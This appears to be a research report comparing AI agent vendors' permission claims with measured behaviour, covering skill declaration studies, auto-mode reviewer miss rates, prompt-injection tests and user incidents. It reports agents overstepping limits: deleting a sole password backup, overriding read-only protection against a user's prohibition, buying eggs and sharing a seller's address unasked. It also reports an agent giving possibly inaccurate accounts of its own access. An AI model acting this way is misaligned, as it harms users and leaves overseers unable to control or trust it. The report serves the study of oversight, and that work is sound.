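- **Process execution**, such as running shell commands
- **Environment**, meaning settings stored on the user's machine
- **Encoding**, such as compressing or encrypting data
- **Credentials**, such as reading passwords and access keys
- **Instruction-level threats**, meaning text written to override or hide things from the agent's user

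Suppose an author declares that a skill reads files and uses the network, but it actually reads files and runs shell commands. Wu and colleagues call the undeclared shell commands under-specification, because they are in A but not in D. The declared network use is over-specification, because it is in D but not in A. Each mismatch counts as one deviation.

To fill the two sets, they combined ordinary code analysis with a language model that reads the prose. The model has to quote the skill to support each capability it reports, and the software discards the claim if it can't find the quotation there.

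They ran this on 49,943 skills from the public registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found 250,706 deviations. At least 80.0% of the skills had one, or 91.0% counting deviations their software couldn't group with similar ones. Of the deviations they classified, they attribute 81.1% to oversights by developers and 18.9% to adversarial intent. They also used the same evidence to help detect malicious skills, and caught 93% of those in a benchmark made up largely of synthetic attacks, but only 64% of the 44 real examples.

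The 80 per cent figure needs qualifying, mainly because it counts omissions as deviations. If a developer writes "summarises your meeting notes" without mentioning that the skill reads files, the description is incomplete but not false, and most readers would assume the skill reads files. Many of the under-specifications are omissions of this kind, which is a much weaker finding than a broken promise.

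The "actual" set also goes beyond actual behaviour because it includes written instructions. Some skills have no code. An instruction to upload a report shows what the author wanted, but the model may ignore it or the harness may block the upload.

The accuracy checks gave different results. Two people reviewed 150 deviations, and in the 122 cases where both could reach a view, the evidence supported the claimed capability between 88% and 98% of the time. Two language models that had played no part in the extraction checked a separate sample, where one upheld 74% of the capability claims and the other 49%. Nobody has checked the intent labels in this way, and the "oversight" share includes about 8,000 deviations classified as ambiguous, so the split between carelessness and malice is best treated as a rough estimate.

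### Do skills declare too little?

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills tend to declare too little, whereas Android developers tended to request too much. A skill's author can list the tools the skill uses in a header field at the top of its main file. Of 6,061 listings with a readable header from two marketplaces, only 770 declared anything. Among those 770, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it didn't need, and 22% matched. Both mistakes appeared in 157 listings.

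Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to enforcement. An Android app couldn't use a permission that its developer hadn't requested. A developer who requested too few permissions would see the app fail and add the missing ones, but one who requested too many would see no problem. The field in a skill doesn't restrict anything, so a skill works just as well when the list is too short.

This explains why lists that are too short persist, but not fully why they are the more common error, since a list that is too long has no consequences for the author either. On ClawHub, 88% of the listings that fill in the field understate what the skill can do, against 31% on skillsmp. The field isn't enforced for listings on either marketplace, so something else must account for much of the pattern, perhaps the kinds of skill on offer or the templates their authors copy.

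A more basic problem with calling these lists understated is that the format's specification defines the field as a list of tools the author pre-approves. In at least one major agent, listing a tool there removes its approval prompt, so an author who leaves out the shell may want the user to see a prompt before each command. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that an omission leaves the prompts in place. Overlong lists are less common, appearing in 304 listings, but they are worse for a user who wants to stay in control because they remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

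The tendency to declare too little seems to be specific to the pre-approval field, and mainly to one marketplace's use of it. The other studies don't show it in skills and tools generally. When Wu and colleagues compared whole descriptions instead of this field alone, 54% of the deviations were undeclared capabilities and the rest were declared capabilities that the skill lacked. Among MCP tools, the most common fault was claiming too much.

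Three of the paper's five authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner. The company hasn't released the underlying scan reports, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner.

### Code that never runs

All these studies rely at least partly on static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. Static analysis may count unused code, such as a leftover test or an abandoned feature, as something the program does.

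Unused code can lower or raise the count of mismatches, depending on what the researchers are looking for. Stowaway did not exclude unused code. If such code called the camera, a surplus camera permission would look necessary, so Felt and colleagues probably undercounted surplus permissions. In a skill, the same code would appear as an undeclared capability and raise the number of deviations.

Pandey and colleagues also ran nearly all of their skills in an isolated test environment. Half of the listings contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve was seen running them. A single session exercises few of a skill's features, so one in twelve is certainly too low an estimate for ordinary use, while half may be too high.

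*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of how often running a skill confirms a static warning. Its software read 68,312 skills and flagged 8,328 as possibly doing more than a user's request required. It then ran the flagged skills on tasks generated from their own instructions and code, and confirmed 6,590 of them, or 79%. This figure doesn't apply exactly to inaccurate descriptions, because the study measured whether skills did more than a request required. Still, it suggests that most static warnings about skills concern behaviour that can occur, while perhaps a fifth aren't confirmed when the skill runs.

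Static analysis also misses some function calls whose targets are set only while the program runs. Stowaway couldn't fully trace such calls in 105 of the 900 Android apps.

### What carries over to large vendors

These rates are not reliable estimates for Anthropic or OpenAI, because most of the MCP tools and skills come from third parties, many of whom probably wrote the description in a few minutes. A large vendor's error rate could be lower, because it has technical writers and lawyers, or higher, because it has far more settings to describe and changes them often.

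One study, *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), does include some skills from large companies. It examined 726 skills from public marketplaces, community collections and the official collections of Anthropic and NVIDIA. Of the 563 that handle personal data, it flagged 307 (54.5%) for possible privacy problems, most often because data reached a recipient that the skill's stated purpose didn't support. The 54.5% covers skills from all sources, not just the two companies.

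The tool's judgements are also not very reliable. It agreed with human reviewers 83.2% of the time, but the reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that about 74% agreement would be expected by chance.

These studies also differ in subject, because they examine what a program *can* do, whereas a vendor's text about permissions mostly describes *when* the product will ask for approval. When it asks depends on the harness, the user's settings and sometimes an automated reviewer on the vendor's servers. Outsiders can't read the code that controls this in a closed product, so they rely on walkthroughs. The vendor's engineers can read it and could run a similar comparison before each release.

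The oldest study here is the closest precedent for testing a large vendor's text. Felt and colleagues tested Google's Android documentation and found far more omissions than errors. The study is fifteen years old and covered reference material for developers, so it is weak evidence of how often today's vendors get things wrong. It does suggest that testers should look for missing cases as well as false sentences.

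The findings on third-party tools matter more directly when a vendor's promise depends on those tools. OpenAI's promise about destructive connector calls, for example, depends on other companies' labels. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how accurate those labels are, but they found that about one tool in ten has an inaccurate or unclear description. If developers are equally careless with the labels, some destructive calls could run without a prompt.

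## Measured rates of asking, blocking and overstepping

Comparing what a vendor writes with its code works only when the code alone determines what the product will do. If the product uses a model as an automated reviewer, even the vendor's engineers can't predict the model's decisions from the source code. They have to test it on many harmful and harmless actions and count how often it decides correctly.

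### A rule and a rate

If a vendor says its product "asks before acting", a single action of the kind named that runs without a prompt contradicts the description. Anthropic described Claude Code's older default this way in its launch post, but wrote that in auto mode Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". In that mode, the reviewer stops some share of the harmful actions and lets the rest run, so a single miss doesn't contradict the description. To judge it, a reader needs to know that share and which actions were used to measure it.

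Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that when auto mode refuses an action, it normally tells the agent to find a safer way instead of asking the user. Claude Code asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session, and ends the run if nobody is there to answer.

Vendors can easily describe what a product usually does as if it always did it. In an October 2026 update to its post on the new default, Anthropic wrote that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". The same page reports an experiment in which the reviewer let 11% of dangerous commands through. Most users would probably take the quoted sentence to mean that every risky action is blocked, which is false by Anthropic's own count.

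### How small miss rates add up

The reviewer's false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful actions that it allows. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

Blocking fewer ordinary actions usually means missing more harmful ones. Auto mode's reviewer runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check on only the actions the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the slower check added, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of harmful ones.

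Suppose a team's agents send 2,000 actions a week, four of them harmful, to a reviewer with these final rates. (Both numbers are invented.) On average, 0.68 harmful actions get through each week, or about 35 a year. The chance that at least one gets through in a given week is just over half. The reviewer also blocks about eight harmless actions a week, which make up roughly seven in ten of the actions it blocks.

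The number of harmful actions that get through depends on how many actions are run as well as on the miss rate. If a vendor halves the miss rate but its customers run twice as many actions, that number stays the same. Volume may well be growing, since Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

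### Anthropic's original figures

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. The 17% comes from 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which the employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. On a third set, 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, the reviewer missed 5.7%.

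The sample is small, at 52 actions. If the reviewer missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The way Anthropic gathered the sample may matter more, because it includes only harmful actions that somebody noticed. The reviewer might also be more likely to miss the ones that nobody noticed.

Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said as broader consent than it was. The company considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action by hand. It therefore matters how many people are in the second group.

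### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic first reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts concern routine commands. Even an attentive user would approve those, so neither figure shows that users are careless. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude submits for approval is a more informative comparison, although a plan also gives users more to disagree with.

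To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer.

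The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them objected, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. In the table, the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, which suggests that approval by tired people would add little as a second check.

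A difference of 800 to 6 is far too large to be chance, but it does depend on the setting. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about borderline cases. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the study had reused nine commands, a reviewer that always missed the same one would also have scored 89%.

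The experiment did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier 0.4% figure suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but it comes from different actions and an earlier version.

Vendors are well placed to run this kind of test because they can alter a live prompt, which outsiders usually can't. The experiment is good evidence that Anthropic's reviewer did better than these testers on these commands. It doesn't show what the miss rate would be on another company's work, and readers can't check how hard the commands were because the post doesn't list them. The result also supports a change of default that Anthropic announced in the same post. That doesn't justify dismissing the figures, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

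### Real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

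This evidence is weaker than the experiment. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people who approve by hand may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions for milder reasons, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if the reviewer were no better.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks over two weeks. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then retested it with those attacks and others Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new cases. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

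Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks off, so auto mode's reviewer could lower the rate very little. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer, so the effect of the permission mode was easier to see. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

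### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. Some requests named the exact job, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Alongside the correct items were similar ones that the user had no right to touch.

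For each request, the researchers listed the items that the agent was allowed to change, based on the owner, ticket and environment, and counted any action on anything else as harmful. Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a model classified each as harmful or harmless. A person rechecked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| | Anthropic's first figures | The stress test |
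|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful actions | employees' real sessions | requests written to be ambiguous |
| What made an action harmful | an employee refused it, or somebody flagged it later | it affected something outside the permitted list |
| Harmful actions allowed | 17% of 52 | 81.0% of 142 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 | 19.8% of 111 |

The difference is too large to be sampling error, since the upper end of the interval around 17% is only about 30%, but it doesn't mean that either team miscounted. Ji and colleagues write that their rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, and the main reason is the choice of tasks. Anthropic started from overreach that arose in ordinary work. The stress test put permitted and forbidden items side by side, so the reviewer repeatedly had to make its hardest judgement, which is whether the user's consent covers a particular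 item.

The figures also differ because they rest on different definitions. The researchers' list treats cancelling a colleague's minor test job as being as harmful as cancelling a production job, but an Anthropic employee might never have flagged the cancelled test job.

Exemptions from review explain about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two miss rates. Anthropic's design exempts some kinds of action, but the 81.0% miss rate includes them. Among the actions it checked, the reviewer allowed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

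Claude completed 29.7% of the same tasks safely with permission checks off and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of only about four tasks.

The reviewer's miss rate for a team depends on how much of the team's work resembles each test. If a quarter of the harmful actions in the team's sessions were like those in the stress test and the rest were like Anthropic's 52, the reviewer would miss about a third of the total. Neither source shows the real mix.

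### Results for later versions

The stress test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the April version of auto mode. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the code repository and added a category of actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve. The 81% and 17% figures are therefore out of date.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a later version, 2.1.288, in October. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode, against 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks in which the request looked harmless, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. These percentages are of all tasks, including those in which the agent never attempts anything harmful, so they are not miss rates.

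They also don't measure the reviewer that Anthropic ships. Wu and colleagues kept Claude Code's rules and two-stage process but used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The runs without approval also used a different harness, so auto mode may not account for all of the difference.

In a cleaner comparison, the researchers replaced auto mode's reviewer with their own system, which tries each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and judges the result. With the same harness, agent and reviewer model, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first benchmark and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. The researchers designed both the system and the second benchmark, which probably inflates the larger improvement. The results still suggest that a reviewer's miss rate depends heavily on what information the vendor gives it.

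### Overeager agents

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents attempt things they shouldn't when permission checks are switched off. They built 500 scenarios around harmless requests and ran about 7,500 trials on four products: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. They counted a trial as overeager if the agent changed something the request didn't authorise or read a file they had marked as sensitive.

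In one scenario the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only backup of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the backup.

Three models ran in all four products, with these overeager rates:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
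| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so a model's rate is a poor guide to how a product built on it will behave. Qu and colleagues plausibly credit OpenHands's design, which has the agent ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the other products, so doing less work doesn't explain its lower rate. But the products differ in other ways, and the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out.

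The rates are probably somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the software had flagged as overeager were not. All these errors came from one type of scenario.

The researchers tested Claude Code on 76 scenarios, with and without a prompt passage headed "Scope of consent" that spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. In the paper's best-known result, Claude Code running GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model, overstepped in none of the scenarios with the passage and in 13 (17.1%) without it. With Sonnet 4.6, removing the passage raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

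The size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and when they varied the wording, files and other features more widely, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6, though its direction stayed the same. Users rarely write out what an agent may not do, so a tester who spells out these limits will tend to make the agent look more careful than it is in ordinary use.

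### Acting on vague instructions

Ji, who led the stress test, also led a larger study of unclear requests, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worded each of 69 maintenance tasks in 32 ways to produce the 2,208 prompts of a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The researchers turned off approval prompts and used fixed checks, rather than a model judge, to see whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or gone further than necessary.

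Agents crossed at least one such boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The abstract reports 55.8–67.8%, but the results in the body of the paper show that this range covers only runs in which the agent acted, and excludes the many in which it asked a question or stopped.

| Product and model | Acted | Asked the user | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
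| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

The choice of denominator changes the comparison. Claude Code with Haiku and OpenCode (an open-source agent) with DeepSeek both overstepped on 55.8% of the requests they acted on. But OpenCode with DeepSeek almost never asked, so it overstepped on 46.3% of all requests, compared with 27.0% for Claude Code. A user who wants to know how often a request will go wrong needs the rates for all requests.

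Naming the target precisely made the most difference. When the prompt identified it exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs where they acted. When the wording could fit several items, they did so in only 8.6%. The possible damage had little effect on whether agents acted. They acted on 65.5% of the low-risk versions and 64.0% of the high-risk ones.

The researchers made the prompts vague on purpose, simulated many of the services and used fairly small models, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary work goes wrong. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested models in conditions closer to ordinary work. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model play the user from there. Across 900 continuations, three newer models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a 1-to-10 overeagerness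 scale, and about seven in ten runs got the lowest score. But the rate of specific oversteps ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the scenario.

### Overstepping a task without breaking a permission

An agent can overstep without breaking a documented permission, and vice versa. It oversteps when it does more than the user asked. It breaks a documented permission when it does something the vendor's text says it won't do under the current settings.

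The agents that deleted the password backup overstepped badly, but the researchers had switched off the permission checks, and no vendor promises a prompt when those checks are off. Michael and Roesner recorded a draft made without a permission prompt. That was a gap between what the vendor writes and what the product does, but it was not an overstep, because they had asked for the draft.

Lim and Neo tested whether models would override the protection on a read-only file, then repeated the test with an explicit prohibition from the user in `CLAUDE.md`. With the prohibition, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped overriding the protection entirely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, continued to do so. Kimi K3 disobeyed the user, which is worse than guessing wrongly about a vague request. It still broke no documented permission, because the harness doesn't enforce `CLAUDE.md`.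 Moonshot had reported that Kimi K3 could be excessively proactive, so its description was accurate in this respect.

If auto mode's reviewer lets a harmful action through, that is consistent with Anthropic's published error rates but contradicts its statement that "risky ones are blocked". Whether it counts as a gap between what Anthropic writes and what the product does therefore depends on which statement the tester uses. Deny rules are applied before the reviewer, so if an action covered by a deny rule went through, that single case would show a gap, whatever the reviewer's miss rate.

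## Failures reported by users and journalists

Most people who catch an agent breaking its vendor's promises are using it for an everyday task, such as buying groceries or selling a keyboard. Their reports involve real accounts and real money, which researchers mostly avoid. But the reports are hard to check, because nobody wrote down the settings beforehand and the vendor usually holds the logs. A complaint that an agent acted "without permission" may also describe any of the five situations set out earlier, so the vendor's exact wording matters as much as the event.

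### Operator and the eggs

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in its own web browser, on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) said that the agent "should ask for approval" before finalizing any significant action, such as submitting an order.

About two weeks later, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* asked Operator to find cheap eggs in the neighbourhood. In under ten minutes it bought a dozen for delivery, at a total of $31.43. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that Fowler had asked only for a price comparison, and that OpenAI acknowledged the failure and promised to improve its safeguards. The entry's only source is Fowler's article, but OpenAI's admission leaves little doubt that the purchase happened.

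OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published on launch day, describes a test of the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks the company expected from users. The model made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before risky actions and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories. On average, the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. If that rate applied to purchases and each one were independent, a user who had Operator place ten orders would have had a 57% chance of at least one going through without a request for confirmation. The actual rate for purchases may have been higher or lower.

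OpenAI also estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. If that refers to the number of harmful errors, roughly one task in a hundred would still have gone wrong. Two failures led to the egg purchase. Operator set out to buy eggs when Fowler had asked it to compare prices, and then it paid without asking for the confirmation meant to catch such mistakes.

Whether this was a gap depends on which of OpenAI's statements it is judged by. "Should ask" can express a rule or an expectation, and a 92% success rate is consistent with an expectation. The AI Incident Database describes the safeguard as "requiring user confirmation before purchases", which is firmer than the launch post's wording. But OpenAI also wrote in the system card that asking "ensures" that the user has a chance to intervene before a mistake takes effect, and a model that asks 92% of the time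 can't ensure that. In the system card's examples, the model itself writes the question in the chat ("Should I proceed?"), so the safeguard depended on the model asking at the right moment.

These figures are out of date because OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and announced that the separate Operator site would close. Users reach ChatGPT agent through "agent mode", where Michael and Roesner found no permission settings a year later.

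### A keyboard sale under "Allow Always"

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. According to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, a Czech account of the early controversies, Meta promised in its launch announcement that users would choose which apps to connect and that Muse would ask permission before taking sensitive actions.

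Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. His case is behind the *Guardian* report that Michael and Roesner cite. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* describes screenshots Robb posted, which show a keyboard listed at $15 and a conversation in which Muse gave a buyer his address. The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 that evening and arrived at about 9:15. Muse told him "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the sale. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

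*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta first responded that Muse usually asks for permission. A single case in which Muse didn't ask would not contradict that statement.

Robb initially said he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that he then went through the logs with Meta's staff and added that Muse had asked during setup whether it could message Marketplace buyers once or permanently. He had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address he had entered. Meta said its review had found no breach of the privacy rules in force.

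Meta's interpretation was that Robb had given Muse permission to message buyers, with no end date, and that this covered accepting the offer and giving out the address because Muse did both by message. Robb understood the permission as letting Muse answer questions, not strike deals. He told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, that he thought Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, regardless of what he had allowed.

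Meta's reading is probably closer to how the software works. A harness can easily detect that an agent is trying to send a message, but it can't distinguish "yes, it's still available" from "it's yours, come to this address" unless something reads the text. Robb's reading is closer to how people delegate. Someone who lets a friend answer enquiries about a keyboard would still expect a call before the friend sold it. Permission to send messages is much broader than it sounds, because so many commitments can be made just by sending one. The exact wording of the prompt therefore matters, and according to Robb, Meta promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

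Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Cypriot column that relays the *Guardian*'s account, reports that Robb later told Muse to stop giving out the address and then had friends test it. Muse gave the address to five more people. If the standing permission and the template were still in place, Robb had given the model a new instruction but had not changed any control.

For another item, Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment. No reading of "Allow Always" excuses the error. But a minimum price is an instruction about the task, so the error is evidence about Muse's reliability rather than the permission text.

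### Meta's wording in November

In November 2026, Meta introduced Muse to adults in the UK with a post about how users stay in control. Meta writes that before Muse sends an email, buys something or takes a similar step, it shows the user the planned action and "waits for your go-ahead". Later in the post, Meta explains that purchases always need approval, but users can let Muse do other tasks without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. Muse therefore waits for approval before sending an email only if the user hasn't already given it permission to act without asking.

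The later paragraph improves on "usually asks". Users can learn from it that standing permissions exist and can have a limit, and "Purchases need your approval every time" is an absolute promise that a tester can check. It still wouldn't have helped Robb much, because he was selling, and Meta doesn't say whether accepting an offer for a user's keyboard also needs approval every time. Meta also promises that "each yes covers only what you approved", but Robb and Meta disagreed about what his approval covered.

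Meta's other safeguard, a separate "security agent" that compares Muse's actions with the permissions the user has granted, might not have stopped the sale either. If the standing permission covered every message to a buyer, the security agent would have allowed the messages to Robb's buyer.

### Did Muse read Apple Messages?

Robb and Meta agree on most of what happened. In a dispute from the same month, the two sides disagree even about whether the user gave permission.

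Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, installed Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he uses to test agents. On 19 September, Muse sent him a notification suggesting an article. The idea came from a private conversation with a podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. Aten said he had never allowed Muse to read his messages.

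Aten asked Muse how it knew about the conversation. Muse answered that its Mac app read incoming notifications and that it had no access to chat histories. He then found evidence on his Mac that Muse was syncing the Messages database and had reached row 187,462.

Meta replied on 30 September that Muse can't read Messages unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access in macOS and a Messages connector in Muse. Full Disk Access lets an app read all the files on the computer, including other apps' data. An app can't give itself this permission; the user has to grant it in the system settings (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). David Singleton, a Meta executive, added that even a bug in Muse couldn't bypass these protections, according to NDTV Profit. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse didn't appear in the macOS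 list of apps for that permission.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Mac developer Reece (2026) describes checking part of Meta's claim by adding test code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox. Without Full Disk Access, the app couldn't open the Messages database. When Reece tried to reach the database through another program that already had the permission, macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. The tests ran on Reece's computer and can't show what happened on Aten's, but they support Meta on the general rule.

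Aten's best evidence is the row number, which suggests that Muse had read the database, contrary to what Muse said about notifications. But if Muse had read it, either Full Disk Access was on after all or Muse had got past a control that worked in Reece's tests. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who is sure that Aten granted the permission and won't admit it.

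The number may also be a row position rather than a count of copied messages. Programs that sync a database often store the position of the last row they handled, so a marker at row 187,462 would fit a copy of either the whole history or only the newest messages.

Meta's reply also has a weakness, because Apple enforces only one of the two requirements, Full Disk Access. Patrick Wardle, a macOS security specialist, pointed out that an app with this access can technically read message histories like almost any other file, as TecnoAndroid's *macOS, Apple cambia l'Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse* reports. The other requirement, the Messages connector, is a switch in Meta's own software, so a bug in Muse could certainly bypass it, whereas bypassing Apple's control would be difficult.

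That possibility matters because of a later column by Aten, quoted in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026). He wrote that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" but later found it enabled in Muse's settings. If he remembers correctly, something other than his choice turned the connector on. Even with the connector on, Muse would have needed Full Disk Access to read the database.

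### Why Muse's explanation settles nothing

Aten doubted Muse's explanation, and Singleton called it inaccurate. An agent with every proper permission could have given the same false answer, so the answer doesn't show that Muse acted without permission.

When a user asks a model how it knew something, the model generates a likely answer from the text it has been given. Unless that text includes a record of the relevant tool calls, the model has nothing to check its answer against. Notifications are a plausible source for a fact about someone's messages, so citing them sounds believable whether or not Muse used them. Claude's explanation of the unprompted draft in Michael and Roesner's tests has the same weakness.

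An agent's admissions of fault are no better as evidence than its denials. According to Politis, Muse told Robb that it had wrongly combined two separate permissions, one for the pickup address and one for automatic replies, and had never asked for consent to share the address. This supports Robb's side, but Muse didn't need to combine anything if the approved message template already contained the address, as the review of the logs found. Anyone who accepts this admission but rejects Muse's denial to Aten should have a reason for treating them differently.

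Despite this, Meta advises British users to "ask your Muse what it has access to" as part of a regular check-up. The answer may be reliable if the harness gives the model the current list of permissions. Users would do better to read the settings page, and a tester could compare the model's answer with that page.

### Records that would settle the dispute

Centrum.cz concluded that nobody could choose between the explanations without an independent forensic analysis or a repeat of the incident. The explanations do predict different records, though:

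| Explanation | Full Disk Access on 19 September | Messages connector | Muse's tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aten gave permission and forgot | on | Aten turned it on | read the Messages database |
| A fault in Muse turned the connector on | on | came on without any action by Aten | read the Messages database |
| Muse got past Apple's control | off | on or off | read the Messages database |
| Muse used notifications or screenshots, and Aten misread the row number | on or off | on or off | did not read the database |

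The log of tool calls and background syncing would be the most useful record, because it would show where the text in the notification came from. A dated history of both permissions would show who was right about consent. The current settings can't show this, since either may have changed after 19 September.

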